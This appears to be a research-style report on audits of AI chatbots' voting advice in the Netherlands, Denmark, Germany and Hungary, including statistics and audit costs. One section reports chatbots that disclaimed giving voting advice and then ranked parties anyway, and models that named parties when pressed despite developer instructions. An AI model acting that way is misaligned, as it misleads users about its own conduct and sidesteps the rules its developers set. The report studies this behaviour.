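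| Centre | 15 | 9 | 20 | 12 |
| Farmers | 6 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Pensioners | 4 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **84** | **100** | **52** |

The same chatbot is 84% accurate if the profiles mirror the electorate and 52% accurate if every party gets the same number of profiles. The higher figure is a fair estimate of how many voters would get good advice, but the chatbot would still tell every Farmers' Party supporter to vote for another party. An auditor therefore needs to report the results for each party.

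Running the same profiles through an ordinary matching formula also helps, because candidates sometimes disagree with their own party so often that another party is closer to their views. The formula shows when a chatbot's "wrong" answer was reasonable.

### The Netherlands: two parties out of fifteen

The Dutch Data Protection Authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat (from the French company Mistral) and published the results on 21 October 2025, eight days before a general election. According to Euronews (2025), each chatbot received 200 typical voter profiles for every party in parliament. The authority compared the chatbots' advice with the results of StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two Dutch voting advice applications.

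Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), the authority's press release, reports that the chatbots' first choice was either the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA in over 56% of cases. The PVV is Geert Wilders' far-right party, and GroenLinks-PvdA is an alliance of the greens and Labour. For one chatbot, the two parties' combined share was over 80%. The liberal parties D66 and VVD, the Socialist Party and the animal-rights party PvdD came first much less often. The farmers' party BBB, the Christian Democratic CDA, the orthodox Protestant SGP and DENK, which has many supporters of Turkish and Moroccan descent, almost never came first, even when the profile matched their views exactly.

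GMA News' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* compares the 56% of recommendations that went to the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA with opinion polls, which had the two parties at 20% and 16%. But popularity shouldn't matter, because the test used equal numbers of profiles for each party. Fifteen parties held seats at the time, so if every profile had been matched with its own party, these two would have come first in 2 cases out of 15, or 13%. At least 43% of the recommendations must therefore have matched another party's typical voter with one of these two. For the chatbot that recommended them more than 80% of the time, at least two-thirds must have done so. Some of these mismatches may have been small, since a typical voter of one party can be almost as close to another.

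DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the PVV received 30% of first choices and GroenLinks-PvdA 25%, with right-wing preferences leading to the PVV and left-wing preferences to GroenLinks-PvdA. If this account is right, the press release overstates the problem when it describes the two parties as coming up regardless of what the user asks. The chatbots apparently distinguished left-wing from right-wing voters, but not finer differences in their preferences.

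Nationaal Kiezersonderzoek's *Kernbevindingen rapport 'Veelstemmig'* (2026), which summarises the Dutch national election study, describes a country where the big parties of the past have gone and small and medium-sized ones dominate. D66, which the chatbots seldom put first, won the election the following week.

A different Dutch test from the same month found different favourites. IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for* reports that Grok usually recommended the VVD, ChatGPT recommended D66, and Microsoft's Copilot declined to choose. Gemini changed its advice, partly because of earlier messages in the chat. Voter-profile tests that start every conversation afresh will miss what a chatbot has picked up about a real user over months of conversation, which may affect its advice alongside the views the user lists.

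### Why a pull towards the poles differs from a left-wing slant

A chatbot with a left-wing slant would shift everyone's advice to the left, whereas the Dutch chatbots seem to have shifted the advice for left-wing and right-wing voters in opposite directions. These two faults can be equally large and still look completely different in an audit. Suppose there are five parties, at −8, −4, 0, +4 and +8 on a left-right scale, and five voters, each of whom agrees fully with a different party.

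| Voter | Advice from a left-slanted chatbot | Advice from a polarising chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | −8 | −8 |
| −4 | −8 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 or +8, equally often |
| +4 | 0 | +8 |
| +8 | +4 | +8 |
| **Average advice** | **−3.2** | **0** |
| **Average error** | **3.2** | **3.2** |

An auditor who looked only at the average would detect the left-slanted chatbot but miss the polarising one. The Dutch results would also nearly cancel out in an average, with 30% for one side and 25% for the other.

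The faults also harm different people. A left slant takes votes from right-wing parties. The polarising chatbot serves voters at either end well but fails those in between, and if many people followed its advice, centrist parties would lose seats. Making the model less left-wing wouldn't help, and might make things worse by sending more centre voters to the far right.

"Poles" is a slight exaggeration, though, because the chatbots rarely put the Socialist Party first, which is further left than GroenLinks-PvdA on the economy. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA had also finished first and second in the previous election, in 2023, so the chatbots may have been choosing the biggest party on each side. But the VVD won only one seat fewer than GroenLinks-PvdA in 2023, and the chatbots still put it first far less often.

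### Denmark: left-leaning answers, mixed advice

In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl and two colleagues at Denmark's National Centre for AI in Society (CAISA) ran two tests that together separate a chatbot's own position from its voting advice. They tested models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families without giving them any background on Danish politics. In the first test, the models took positions on statements from the candidate tests that Danish media run before elections. The University of Copenhagen reports that all of them landed in the centre or left of it, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party.

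In the second test, the researchers created fictitious voters from real candidates' recorded answers and asked the chatbots to recommend parties for them. The chatbots disproportionately often recommended the Red–Green Alliance (far left), the Moderates (centre) and Liberal Alliance (free-market right), rather than the parties they agreed with most, the Social Democrats and The Alternative. Some models never put the Conservative People's Party, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first.

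So neither test can replace the other. In the second, Danish chatbots favoured Liberal Alliance for voters on the right, and the main losers seem to have been its rivals on that side. A regulator who had only the first test might instead expect the chatbots to steer voters to the left. The second gives some support to that expectation, because all three neglected parties are right of centre.

Party size doesn't explain this pattern well. In the 2022 election, Venstre won more votes than any of the three favoured parties, and the Red–Green Alliance won fewer than any of the three neglected ones. Confusion over Venstre's name, which means "left" although the party is centre-right, wouldn't explain why the models also neglected the Conservative People's Party, whose name makes its politics clear.

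The university's summary gives no percentages, so it's unclear how lopsided the advice was. It's also unclear whether a matching formula would have sent some Conservative candidates to Liberal Alliance too, since the two parties agree on a good deal. But a formula wouldn't normally leave Venstre without a single first choice, so that result is more worrying. Danish voters heard about it only after they had voted.

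### Germany: real voters instead of invented ones

Atkinson and Saproza, political scientists at LUISS University in Rome, published a more favourable assessment in November 2026. They used survey answers from 6,022 Germans who had told the German Longitudinal Election Study how they voted in the 2025 federal election. These voters had placed themselves on 11-point scales for taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy versus economic growth, and rated each issue's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash the answers in tables of 20 voters at a time, without their party, age or education, and it filled in the party each should vote for.

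A real voter has no known correct match, so the researchers needed a formula to judge the advice. They took the parties' positions from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey and calculated how well each party fits each voter:

fit = −(sum over the three issues of importance × distance between voter and party)

A perfect match scores 0. Suppose an invented voter is at 6 on taxes (importance 3), 9 on immigration (importance 5) and 7 on climate (importance 2). A conservative party at 8 on all three issues scores −(3×2 + 5×1 + 2×1) = −13. A far-right party at 7, 11 and 10 scores −(3×1 + 5×2 + 2×3) = −19, so the conservatives fit better. If the voter moved one point on immigration, to 10, the conservatives would score −18 and the far-right party −14, so the far-right party would fit better.

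For just over half of the respondents, Gemini recommended a party that fitted them better than the one they had voted for. For just over a third it recommended the same party, and for about 12% it recommended one that fitted worse. The average improvement equalled moving about 1.5 points closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance. The predicted gain was 43% larger for the people least interested in politics than for the most interested, and 32% larger for those with the least formal education than for those with the most.

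Gemini's choice matched the best-fitting party for 68% of respondents. Its errors favoured the AfD, which it recommended to 29% of the sample, compared with 19–20% under the formula and just under 15% who reported voting for it. Die Linke, the party furthest to the left, was the best fit for about 5% of respondents but got under 2% of Gemini's recommendations. Gemini also rarely recommended the BSW, which combines left-wing economics with opposition to immigration. When the researchers repeated the exercise, 85% of respondents got the same party again, and each party's share of the recommendations barely changed.

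Most of the mistaken recommendations were for a party on the same side of politics as the one the formula chose. The extra AfD recommendations mainly went to people whom the formula matched with the conservative CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. Most of the people who should have been recommended Die Linke but weren't got the centre-left SPD instead, but a sizeable share of those who should have got the BSW were recommended the AfD. The comparison with the formula is more reliable than the comparison with reported votes, because those votes reflect things the three issues can't capture and some AfD voters may not have admitted how they voted.

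### How real is the benefit?

The study's design explains part of the gain in fit. Gemini had only each respondent's views on taxes, immigration and climate to go on, and the researchers scored its advice on those same issues. The respondents had also considered their pensions, their rent, the war in Ukraine and their opinion of the candidates when they voted. Almost any adviser that considered only the three scored issues would do better on them than the respondents' own choices. Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge that a better match on these issues isn't the same as a better vote.

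One result suggests that this matters a good deal. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, the largest gains were among people who had voted for the BSW or Die Linke, the two parties Gemini almost never recommended. These voters may have chosen badly, but the BSW campaigned heavily on ending the war in Ukraine, and someone who voted for it for that reason would appear in the data as needing correction.

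The same doubt applies to the larger gains among people with little interest in politics, because they may rely more on considerations the survey left out. Alternatively, they could know less about the parties, in which case the advice would help them. A stricter test would give the chatbot two of the three issues and score its recommendation on the third. If the fit still improved, the chatbot would have found a party closer to the voter's views in general, not just to the answers in the table.

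### What might explain the favourites

Chatbots whose own answers lean left have over-recommended the PVV, the AfD and Liberal Alliance, so that lean can't fully explain their recommendations. Atkinson and Saproza suggest several other causes, including that controversial parties get more coverage and so appear more often in the training text, and that Gemini may place parties differently from the experts. If it rates the CDU/CSU as softer on immigration than it is, it will send voters who want strict immigration policy to the AfD. This is plausible because models often got the CDU/CSU's positions wrong in the tests by Batzner and colleagues described earlier.

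They also raise the possibility that the model uses a different rule for matching. Under the proximity rule used by the formula, a voter prefers the nearest party. Under what political scientists call a directional rule, a voter prefers the party that pushes hardest for the voter's side:

directional score = (voter − midpoint) × (party − midpoint)

On a scale from 1 to 11, the midpoint is 6. A voter at 8 on immigration agrees exactly with a party at 8 and is three points away from a party at 11. The directional rule multiplies the voter's distance from the midpoint by the party's, giving the first party 2 × 2 = 4 and the second 2 × 5 = 10, so it matches a mildly restrictive voter with the most restrictive party. Likewise, it would match a voter at 4 with a party at 1. A chatbot that worked this way would steer voters towards both extremes without favouring either.

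This fits the AfD and the PVV very well, and the Red–Green Alliance and Liberal Alliance reasonably well. It doesn't fit Die Linke or the Dutch Socialist Party, which should have benefited but didn't, and it doesn't explain the popularity of Denmark's Moderates. Perhaps chatbots pick whichever party has the clearest public image on the issue that stands out in the profile. That would also explain why they neglect broad parties such as the CDA and Venstre. This is a guess, but an auditor could test it by changing one answer in a profile at a time and recording which changes alter the recommendation.

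The neglect of Die Linke and the BSW in the German study may have a more mundane cause. The prompt asked for the name of a party but didn't list the options, so Gemini had to supply the names itself and could more easily miss less prominent parties. Repeating the test with all seven names in random order would show how much of the neglect comes from this. If the neglect disappeared, voters could avoid the problem by pasting a list of parties into the chat. A list is less useful if the model has no information about a party's positions, as can happen with a new party.

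### How many voters ask

In October 2025 the AlgoSoc research consortium asked 1,220 Dutch citizens how likely they were to use ChatGPT or another AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues. According to AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI for election* (2025), 10% said they were likely to, 13% said they might and 77% said they were unlikely to. Likely use fell with age, from 17.2% among those aged 18–34 to 8.4% among those aged 35–54 and 5.9% among those over 55.

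The consortium extrapolates this to roughly 1.8 million people, which looks too high because it is a tenth of the entire Dutch population, including children. A tenth of the roughly 13.5 million eligible voters would be about 1.4 million. The number who actually asked a chatbot whom to vote for may be lower still, because the survey measured intentions and covered questions about election issues as well as parties. AlgoSoc argues that the true figure could be higher because people underreport behaviour they find embarrassing. It could also have risen since, as more people have started using AI.

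Ordinary voting aids reach far more people. The research firm Ipsos I&O surveyed 3,963 eligible voters for the Dutch interior ministry after the local elections of March 2026. *Ervaringen van kiesgerechtigden bij de Gemeenteraadsverkiezingen 2026* (Carmiggelt and van de Koppel, 2026) reports that 44% had come across an online voting aid such as StemWijzer or Kieskompas in the weeks before the vote. The questionnaire offered three other sources of information, but not chatbots. If governments added chatbots to surveys they already run, they would soon have better figures than AlgoSoc's.

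### Better than nothing, or worse than StemWijzer?

The Dutch authority warns voters not to use chatbots for voting advice and wants developers to prevent it. The German study suggests that many voters would gain from asking a chatbot. These conclusions can be reconciled because the Dutch test compared chatbots with a purpose-built voting aid, while the headline German result compares one with voters' own choices. A chatbot can be worse than StemWijzer and still better than a poorly informed guess, so whether a voter gains by asking one depends on what that voter would have done otherwise.

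Atkinson and Saproza argue that chatbots could reach people who never use a voting aid, since users of voting aids tend to be young, educated and interested in politics. The Dutch surveys don't support this argument for age. People aged 18–34 are the most likely to ask a chatbot, but they are also the most likely to use a voting aid (57%, compared with 28% of people over 65). For many of them, a chatbot would replace a better tool. The argument might still hold for education or interest in politics, but the published AlgoSoc figures aren't broken down by either.

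Even if most individuals gained, the errors would still matter for the election as a whole because they don't cancel out. If one in ten German voters followed Gemini's advice, the AfD's national share would be about one percentage point higher than if the same people had followed the formula. A one-point shift rarely decides who governs, but a chatbot that hardly ever names a party near the 5% threshold could easily keep that party out of parliament. In 2025, the BSW officially fell fewer than 10,000 votes short of the threshold.

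The Dutch warning seems right for countries that have a good voting aid. StemWijzer is free, its method is public, and it includes the small parties. The case for chatbots is stronger where no such tool exists, though nobody has compared their advice with the poorer sources that voters there rely on. The evidence is also ageing, because all three studies used models that developers have since replaced.

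It is hard to make chatbots refuse to give voting advice. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates even when users asked explicitly, but Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried would usually name a party when pressed. In March 2026 the Dutch interior minister, Heerma, told parliament that no Dutch body could act against AI voting aids that gave unreliable information (*Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken*, Bikker and Heerma, 2026). The ministry was relying on talks with the companies while it prepared national legislation to enforce the EU's AI Act, which classes AI systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk.

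The parliamentary questions concerned websites that had built voting aids on top of chatbots for the local elections. The best known, keus.nl, used Anthropic's Claude. Local media had reported that such sites listed parties that didn't exist and asked about matters that councils don't decide, according to a memo by the Ministerie van BZK, *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026). The maker of keus.nl took it offline, calling it an interesting experiment with too many flaws. On 12 March, six days before the vote, the data protection authority warned that chatbots ignore local parties, according to a headline in NL Times' *voting aid* section. Local parties won about a third of the vote in the previous council elections, but most of them exist in only one municipality, so there may be very little text about them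 for a model to learn from.

### Running the test in Africa, Asia and Latin America

The Netherlands, Denmark and Germany all have proportional elections, well-documented parties and established voting advice applications, so findings from them may not carry over to other continents. The Brazilian studies by Soares, Freitas, Nogueira and their colleagues measured chatbots' opinions and their mirroring of users, but didn't test whether a chatbot could match a voter to a party.

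Brazil has some of what a voter-profile test requires. Atkinson and Saproza cite a 2011 paper by Marzuca, Serdült and Welp whose title calls Questão Pública the first voting advice application in Latin America. An auditor could copy presidential candidates' recorded answers into profiles, much as the Danish team did. The lower house would be much harder, because about 10,000 people stood for it in 2022 and a chatbot is unlikely to have reliable information about more than a small fraction of them. For that election, the auditor could probably test only whether the chatbot names the right party.

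In India, a profile would also need to include the voter's state, because many parties compete in only one or two states. Recommending a Tamil party to a voter in Punjab would be wrong, however well its policies matched the voter's views.

The method has a more serious problem where policy doesn't separate the parties. Kenyan parties, for example, often form around a leader and an alliance of regions, and two rivals may give nearly identical answers to a policy questionnaire. An auditor could make the match clearer by adding the voter's home region or ethnic group to the profile. But a chatbot that then named the expected party would be guessing the voter's choice from their identity, and many Kenyans would reasonably object to such advice even when the guess was right.

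## When a new party is missing: the Hungarian election of 2026

On 12 April 2026, the Tisza party won Hungary's parliamentary election and ended 16 years of rule by Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party. Few Hungarians had heard of Tisza before 2024, when Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, became its leader. Political Capital (2026), a research institute in Budapest, reports that Tisza won 53.2% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, while Fidesz won 38.6% and 52 seats. Three weeks before the election, ChatGPT had left Tisza out of most of its answers, even when the user agreed with the party on everything.

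### The Liberties audit

*Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) is a preliminary report, dated 7 April, from the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a campaigning group based in Berlin. It describes a voter-profile test like the Dutch and Danish ones. Liberties' researchers built a profile for each of the five parties with a national list from the positions recorded by Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting advice application. They gave the profiles to the free versions of ChatGPT on 23 March and Gemini on 24 March, using a Hungarian connection and language setting and a clean session each time.

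One prompt asked whom the user should vote for, and the other asked what percentage of the user's views matched each party. With five profiles, ten repetitions, two chatbots and two questions, the researchers collected 200 answers. The April report covers only the Tisza and Fidesz profiles, so its figures come from 80 of them. These are the results for the voting question:

| Out of ten answers | ChatGPT | Gemini |
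|---|---|---|
| *Tisza profile* | | |
| Picked Tisza as the best fit | 0 | 1 |
| Mentioned Tisza at all | 2 | 7 |
| Named parties that weren't standing | 10 | 10 |
| *Fidesz profile* | | |
| Picked Fidesz as the best fit | 5 | 10 |
| Mentioned Tisza at all | 1 | 5 |
| Named parties that weren't standing | 9 | 9 |

ChatGPT named the Democratic Coalition (DK), a small left-wing party, as the closest match in half of its answers to the Tisza profile. Arning (2026) warned before the election, in *2026 Hungarian Elections and AI*, that advice like this could lead people to waste their votes. The warning was justified, because only Tisza, Fidesz and the radical-right Mi Hazánk crossed the threshold for seats, according to Political Capital.

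When asked for percentages, ChatGPT gave them for both Fidesz and DK in 18 of 20 answers, but never for Tisza. Its percentages were also unstable. It put the match between the Fidesz profile and the Socialist party MSZP at 25–35% in one answer and 60–70% in another. Gemini gave Tisza a percentage in 18 of 20 answers, but it sometimes put almost all the opposition parties at the same distance from the Fidesz profile.

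The finding about parties that weren't standing is weaker for the percentage question, because that prompt asked about "each party" without mentioning an election. It was therefore reasonable to include the liberal party Momentum, which wasn't standing in 2026, but not to leave out Tisza.

The final report followed on 21 July, with proposals for regulators, according to MLex's *ChatGPT, Gemini need stronger electoral prompt safeguards, EU campaigners say* (2026). It extended the analysis to all five parties and seems to have changed one result. GMX's *AI chatbots give 'inaccurate and unreliable' voting advice* reports that ChatGPT failed to recommend Tisza in 90% of cases, and Marton (2026), in the Norwegian news article *Ga ChatGPT valgvinnerens politikk*, reports that ChatGPT identified the party in at most one attempt in ten. The April report had said that ChatGPT never identified it.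 Reclassifying a single answer would be enough to explain the difference.

GMX adds that, overall, 96% of the two chatbots' answers named parties that weren't on the national ballot. Eva Simon of Liberties stresses that the study does not claim to show any effect on the election result (Simon, in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*).

### What ten repetitions can show

Ten answers give only a rough idea of how often a chatbot makes a mistake. If ChatGPT picked Tisza 31% of the time in the long run, it would still miss the party ten times in a row about 2.5% of the time (0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.025). By the usual 95% standard, a result of 0 out of 10 is therefore compatible with any true rate up to about 31%. The same calculation gives these ranges for the other results:

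| Result | Count | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT picks Tisza (April report) | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| ChatGPT picks Tisza (final report) | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| ChatGPT picks Fidesz | 5 of 10 | 19–81% |
| Gemini picks Tisza | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| Gemini picks Fidesz | 10 of 10 | 69–100% |
| ChatGPT gives Tisza a percentage | 0 of 20 | 0–17% |

Gemini clearly recognised the Fidesz profile more reliably than the Tisza profile. If it had been equally good at both, a gap as large as 10 to 1 would occur by chance only about once in 8,400 tests. ChatGPT's failure to give Tisza a percentage is also well established, since it gave one to Fidesz and DK in nearly every answer. The tendency of both chatbots to name parties that weren't standing is well established too.

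The evidence that ChatGPT recognised Fidesz voters more often than Tisza voters is weaker. A gap of 5 to 0 would occur by chance about 3% of the time, but the final report's figure makes the gap 5 to 1, which would occur by chance about 14% of the time. The estimate that ChatGPT recognises Fidesz voters half the time is also imprecise, because the true rate could be one in five or four in five.

These intervals cover only the randomness in a chatbot's answers to one prompt on one day. Liberties used a single wording for each question and tested each chatbot on a single date, so the results might have differed with another wording or a week later. The group calls its findings indicative rather than definitive.

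### Why Tisza went missing

Outdated knowledge is the explanation that best fits the pattern. DK, Momentum and MSZP ran on a joint list against Fidesz in 2022, and all three still appeared in ChatGPT's answers four years later. In *Orbán Viktor felé terelte a magyarokat a mesterséges intelligencia*, a commentary in the newspaper *Népszava*, Rónay (2026) argues that the error only looks like bias towards Orbán. On this view, the models had some fifteen years of government communication, press coverage and analysis about Fidesz to learn from, and much less text about Tisza.

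A model's training cutoff probably isn't the whole explanation. Tisza won about 30% of the vote in the European elections of June 2024, so even a model without very recent training text could have come across it. But models can give outdated answers even when their training text includes newer facts. In the summer of 2024, Haman and Školník (2024), in *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?*, asked ChatGPT which group each party belonged to in the European Parliament, and among the larger parties it was wrong only about Fidesz. They attributed the error to the training cutoff, but Fidesz had left its group in March 2021, more than two years before the cutoff. The model had probably seen the correct answer, but had seen the old one far more often.

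Gemini mentioned Tisza in seven of ten answers to the Tisza profile, so it evidently had some information about the party, though it may have had the name but not the policies. Chatbots can also overlook older parties. The satirical Two-Tailed Dog Party (MKKP) had stood in the two previous elections and had a national list in 2026, but ChatGPT gave it a percentage in only one of 20 answers. The underlying problem may be that there is too little text about a party, and being new is one reason for that.

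Free chatbots could search the web and find Tisza, so a search should have supplied the missing information about the party. The *AI Information Map*, a project of the Media and Journalism Research Center (MJRC), tested the free versions of ten AI assistants with questions about Hungary between June 2025 and April 2026. ChatGPT cited about 13 sources per answer. Across all ten assistants, Tisza's website accounted for 3.4% of the citations in Hungarian-language answers about politics.

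The chatbots may not have searched in the Liberties test, though. MJRC's questions, such as what the main political issues were, obviously call for current information. But a chatbot that receives a long list of the user's opinions might try to match them from memory. The April report doesn't record whether either chatbot searched. If neither did, outdated knowledge and the lack of a search together caused the error, since either a newer model or a successful search could have prevented it.

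A general shortage of Hungarian text is a less convincing explanation. When prompted in Hungarian, Gemini recognised the Fidesz profile every time, and the assistants that MJRC tested cited more than 1,000 outlets. Pro-government control of much of the press doesn't easily explain why ChatGPT left Tisza out either, because hostile articles would still have named the party, though it could have affected how the models described Tisza.

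Political slant is an even weaker explanation, at least for ChatGPT. In 2024 Haman and Školník asked ChatGPT to rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly it would recommend each party in the European Parliament. The average was 7.06 for the Greens, 6.75 for the Social Democrats, 6.16 for the centre-right group that Tisza later joined, and 2.78 for the nationalist Identity and Democracy group. In its explanations, ChatGPT also marked parties down for Euroscepticism. A model that gives these ratings should have favoured Tisza over Fidesz. A left slant might help explain why ChatGPT sent Tisza voters to DK, but not why it left Tisza out of its lists of percentages.

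The Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz tested four chatbots a few days before the election with questions containing campaign claims from Fidesz and Tisza. Lakmusz's *Before and after the Hungarian elections* reports that Grok repeated false or misleading parts of Fidesz's claims in five of eight answers and made a mistake in only one answer about Tisza's. Copilot made no errors on Fidesz's claims and five on Tisza's. The test is too small to establish a slant in any one chatbot, but it gives no sign that all four favoured the same party.

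The Fidesz profile may also have been easier to match. Fidesz had few rivals with similar positions, whereas DK, Momentum and several other parties also opposed Orbán, as Tisza did. A chatbot that could distinguish government supporters from opposition supporters, but couldn't tell the opposition parties apart, would match the Fidesz profile well and the Tisza profile badly without favouring either party. An ordinary matching formula would show how close DK's positions were to the Tisza profile.

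### How to tell the explanations apart

An auditor could repeat the test, changing one thing at a time. The simplest change is for the prompts to name the five parties that are standing. Liberties' prompts didn't name any, so the chatbots had to supply the names themselves, as Gemini did in the German study.

| Change to the original test | What it would suggest if the chatbot then recognised the Tisza profile |
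|---|---|
| List the five parties | The chatbot had overlooked Tisza but had enough information about its policies |
| List the parties and summarise their policies | The chatbot lacked information about Tisza's policies |
| Turn on web search and confirm that it ran | The chatbot's knowledge was out of date and it hadn't searched |
| Ask in English, with search off | The chatbot handled Hungarian badly or had learned too little from Hungarian text |
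| Summarise the policies but call the parties A to E | The chatbot was reacting to the parties' names |

The version with letters in place of party names would test for slant only if the chatbot still failed when given the same summaries with the real names. If it also failed with the letters, the problem would probably be the matching itself. Since a model might recognise a party from its policies, the auditor could also swap the names, putting Tisza's name above the Fidesz policies. If the recommendation followed the name instead of the policies, that would be strong evidence of slant or of fixed ideas about the parties.

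Search should be off for the language comparison because the language of the question also changes which sources a chatbot finds. In MJRC's data, Hungarian-language newsrooms supplied 20.3% of citations when the question was in Hungarian and 3.7% when it was in English.

Ten repetitions of each version would be too few to distinguish a partial improvement from chance. If a chatbot never picked Tisza in 50 repetitions, its true rate would be below about 7%, and if it picked Tisza in half of them, its true rate would be between about 36% and 64%. Spreading the 50 over several wordings would also show whether the result depended on a particular prompt.

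### Declining to advise, then advising

Both chatbots often wrote that they couldn't tell the user how to vote or calculate an exact match, but then ranked the parties anyway. ChatGPT withheld its percentages in only two of 20 answers. Gemini openly recommended a party only when given the Fidesz profile. An auditor who counted every disclaimer as a refusal would miss both the advice and Gemini's different treatment of Fidesz supporters.

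*DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways developers restrict chatbots' answers. They can add a separate filter that blocks the answer and displays a fixed message, or they can train the model to respond differently. The Hungarian disclaimers look more like the result of training, because advice follows them, whereas a filter would have blocked the whole answer. A model can be trained both to open with a cautious sentence and to do what the user asks.

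Filters were much more visible in 2024. That summer, Haman and Školník asked Gemini in English to rate the parties of each EU country, and it answered only 139 of 648 requests, including 9 of 24 about Hungary. It even refused to answer "What are elections?" ChatGPT never refused the rating requests.

How often a chatbot refused also depended on the language. Stanusch and colleagues tested Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini in ten languages around the 2024 European and American elections, and found major inconsistencies between languages in how the chatbots restricted their answers. The language with the most refusals differed by model. For questions about political figures, *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that the Russian models YandexGPT and GigaChat refused most often in Russian, while GPT and Claude refused more often in Chinese. So an auditor can't assume that a safeguard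 tested in English works the same way in Hungarian.

Results can also depend on how an auditor reaches the chatbot. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026), ChatGPT refused 10% of prompts about the European elections when the researchers entered them by hand, but none when they sent them through the programming interface for software developers. Liberties used the ordinary free chatbots, so its results better reflect what voters would have seen.

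Chatbots have also given voting advice in English despite a policy of caution. Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, four of five chatbots listed candidates to vote for when NPR pushed them, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

Liberties suggests that disclaimers may make bad advice more convincing, because a chatbot that admits its limits seems careful. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it on readers. An experiment could show people the same wrong recommendation with and without the disclaimer and ask how much they trust it. Blocking the answer would have stopped the chatbots from recommending DK to Tisza supporters, but it would also have withheld the list of parties standing, which both chatbots most needed to get right.

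## How many countries can be audited, how well and by whom

An auditor with a good script could put the same political questions to ten chatbots about 50 countries fairly quickly. It would take much longer to find people in each country who can check the translations, score sample answers and say where the parties stand. Suppose the auditor uses two languages per country, 30 questions, three user conditions (undeclared, left-wing and right-wing), five wordings of each question and five repeats:

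answers = 50 countries × 2 languages × 10 models × 30 questions × 3 users × 5 wordings × 5 repeats = 2,250,000

translated questions to check = 50 × 2 × 30 × 5 = 15,000

### Why people are the scarce part

The answers are cheap because a program collects them. At an assumed price of one US cent each, they would cost $22,500, and having an LLM judge score them might double that. Here is the human work, with equally rough assumptions:

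| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Check the translated questions | Two readers, five minutes each | 2,500 |
| Record the parties' positions | Six parties per country, ten minutes per position | 1,500 |
| Check the LLM judge | 100 answers per language version, two coders, three minutes each | 1,000 |

At $30 an hour, these 5,000 hours would cost $150,000, over three times as much as the answers and the judge together. Real prices and wages vary a lot, but the main obstacle is probably finding qualified readers rather than money. Each country needs about 100 hours of work, and an expert on Latvian parties can't fill in for one on Nepali parties. With two readers for each language version, the auditor would need up to 200 readers.

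The auditor also has to use an LLM judge, because human coders who spent three minutes on each answer would need 112,500 hours, or more than 60 years of full-time work. The answers are cheap to collect only through the programming interface for developers, because typing each question into the ordinary app, at one minute per answer, would take 37,500 hours.

The method of access helps explain the sizes of the published audits. Researchers who use the developer interface can collect tens of thousands of answers. Miyazaki and Hall, for example, collected 36,300 observations for a study of party recommendations in Japan by varying an invented voter's gender, region and policy views. For *Boca de IA* (2026), its repeated audit of the Brazilian election, the Rio de Janeiro institute ITS Rio opened a new free account on each of seven chatbots and asked 12 questions per round. Curvale's *Inteligencia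 artificial y elecciones* put just two questions to five models on the day of Ecuador's presidential run-off in April 2025. *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor* (Panho, 2026) describes a larger Brazilian audit, with 18,360 responses across 1,679 conversations. At about 11 responses per conversation, it could follow how the advice developed.

| Audit | Coverage | Models | Answers |
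|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative plan | 50 countries | 10 | 2,250,000 |
| Amayuelas and colleagues | 16 languages | 11 | 73,914 |
| Soares and colleagues | Brazil | 21 | 47,376 |
| Waight and colleagues, national audit | 37 countries | 4 | about 40,000 |
| Miyazaki and Hall | Japan | 5 | 36,300 |
| Audit described by Panho | Brazil | 6 | 18,360 |
| Liberties | Hungary | 2 | 200 |
| ITS Rio, May round | Brazil | 7 | 84 |

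The illustrative plan is about 30 times as large as the biggest of these. Waight and colleagues covered 37 countries with far fewer answers, partly because they compared each model with itself in two languages and so didn't need party positions.

### What to cut first

The five repeats are the easiest thing to cut. In Amayuelas and colleagues' tests, the answers varied far more with the wording of the request than by chance. Suppose, cautiously, that wording causes ten times as much variation as chance. For one model, language and user condition, the uncertainty in the average over 30 questions is then:

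variance = 10 ÷ (30 × 5 wordings) + 1 ÷ (30 × 5 wordings × number of repeats)

Cutting the repeats from five to one removes 80% of the answers but raises the variance by only about 8%, from 0.068 to 0.073. An auditor who can collect more answers gains more from new wordings than from repeats. The exception is a test of how often a chatbot names one particular party, where ten answers leave a very wide margin of error, as in Hungary.

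An auditor can also test fewer models. The 11 models in *Clash of Languages* varied across languages in much the same way, so three of them would have shown most of the pattern. On all 14 topics, scores differed more between languages than between models, by a median factor of 3.4. An auditor will therefore usually learn more about slant by adding a language or a topic than by adding a fourth model.

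Choosing which topics to drop is harder. Amayuelas and colleagues expected language to matter more for questions of values than for technical policy, but the difference they found was small enough to be chance. Language explained 11.4% of the variation on democracy and 2.8% on renewable energy. An auditor could therefore drop renewable energy, but only because someone has already tested it.

None of these savings helps the translators much:

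| Plan | Answers | Translated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full plan | 2,250,000 | 15,000 |
| One repeat instead of five | 450,000 | 15,000 |
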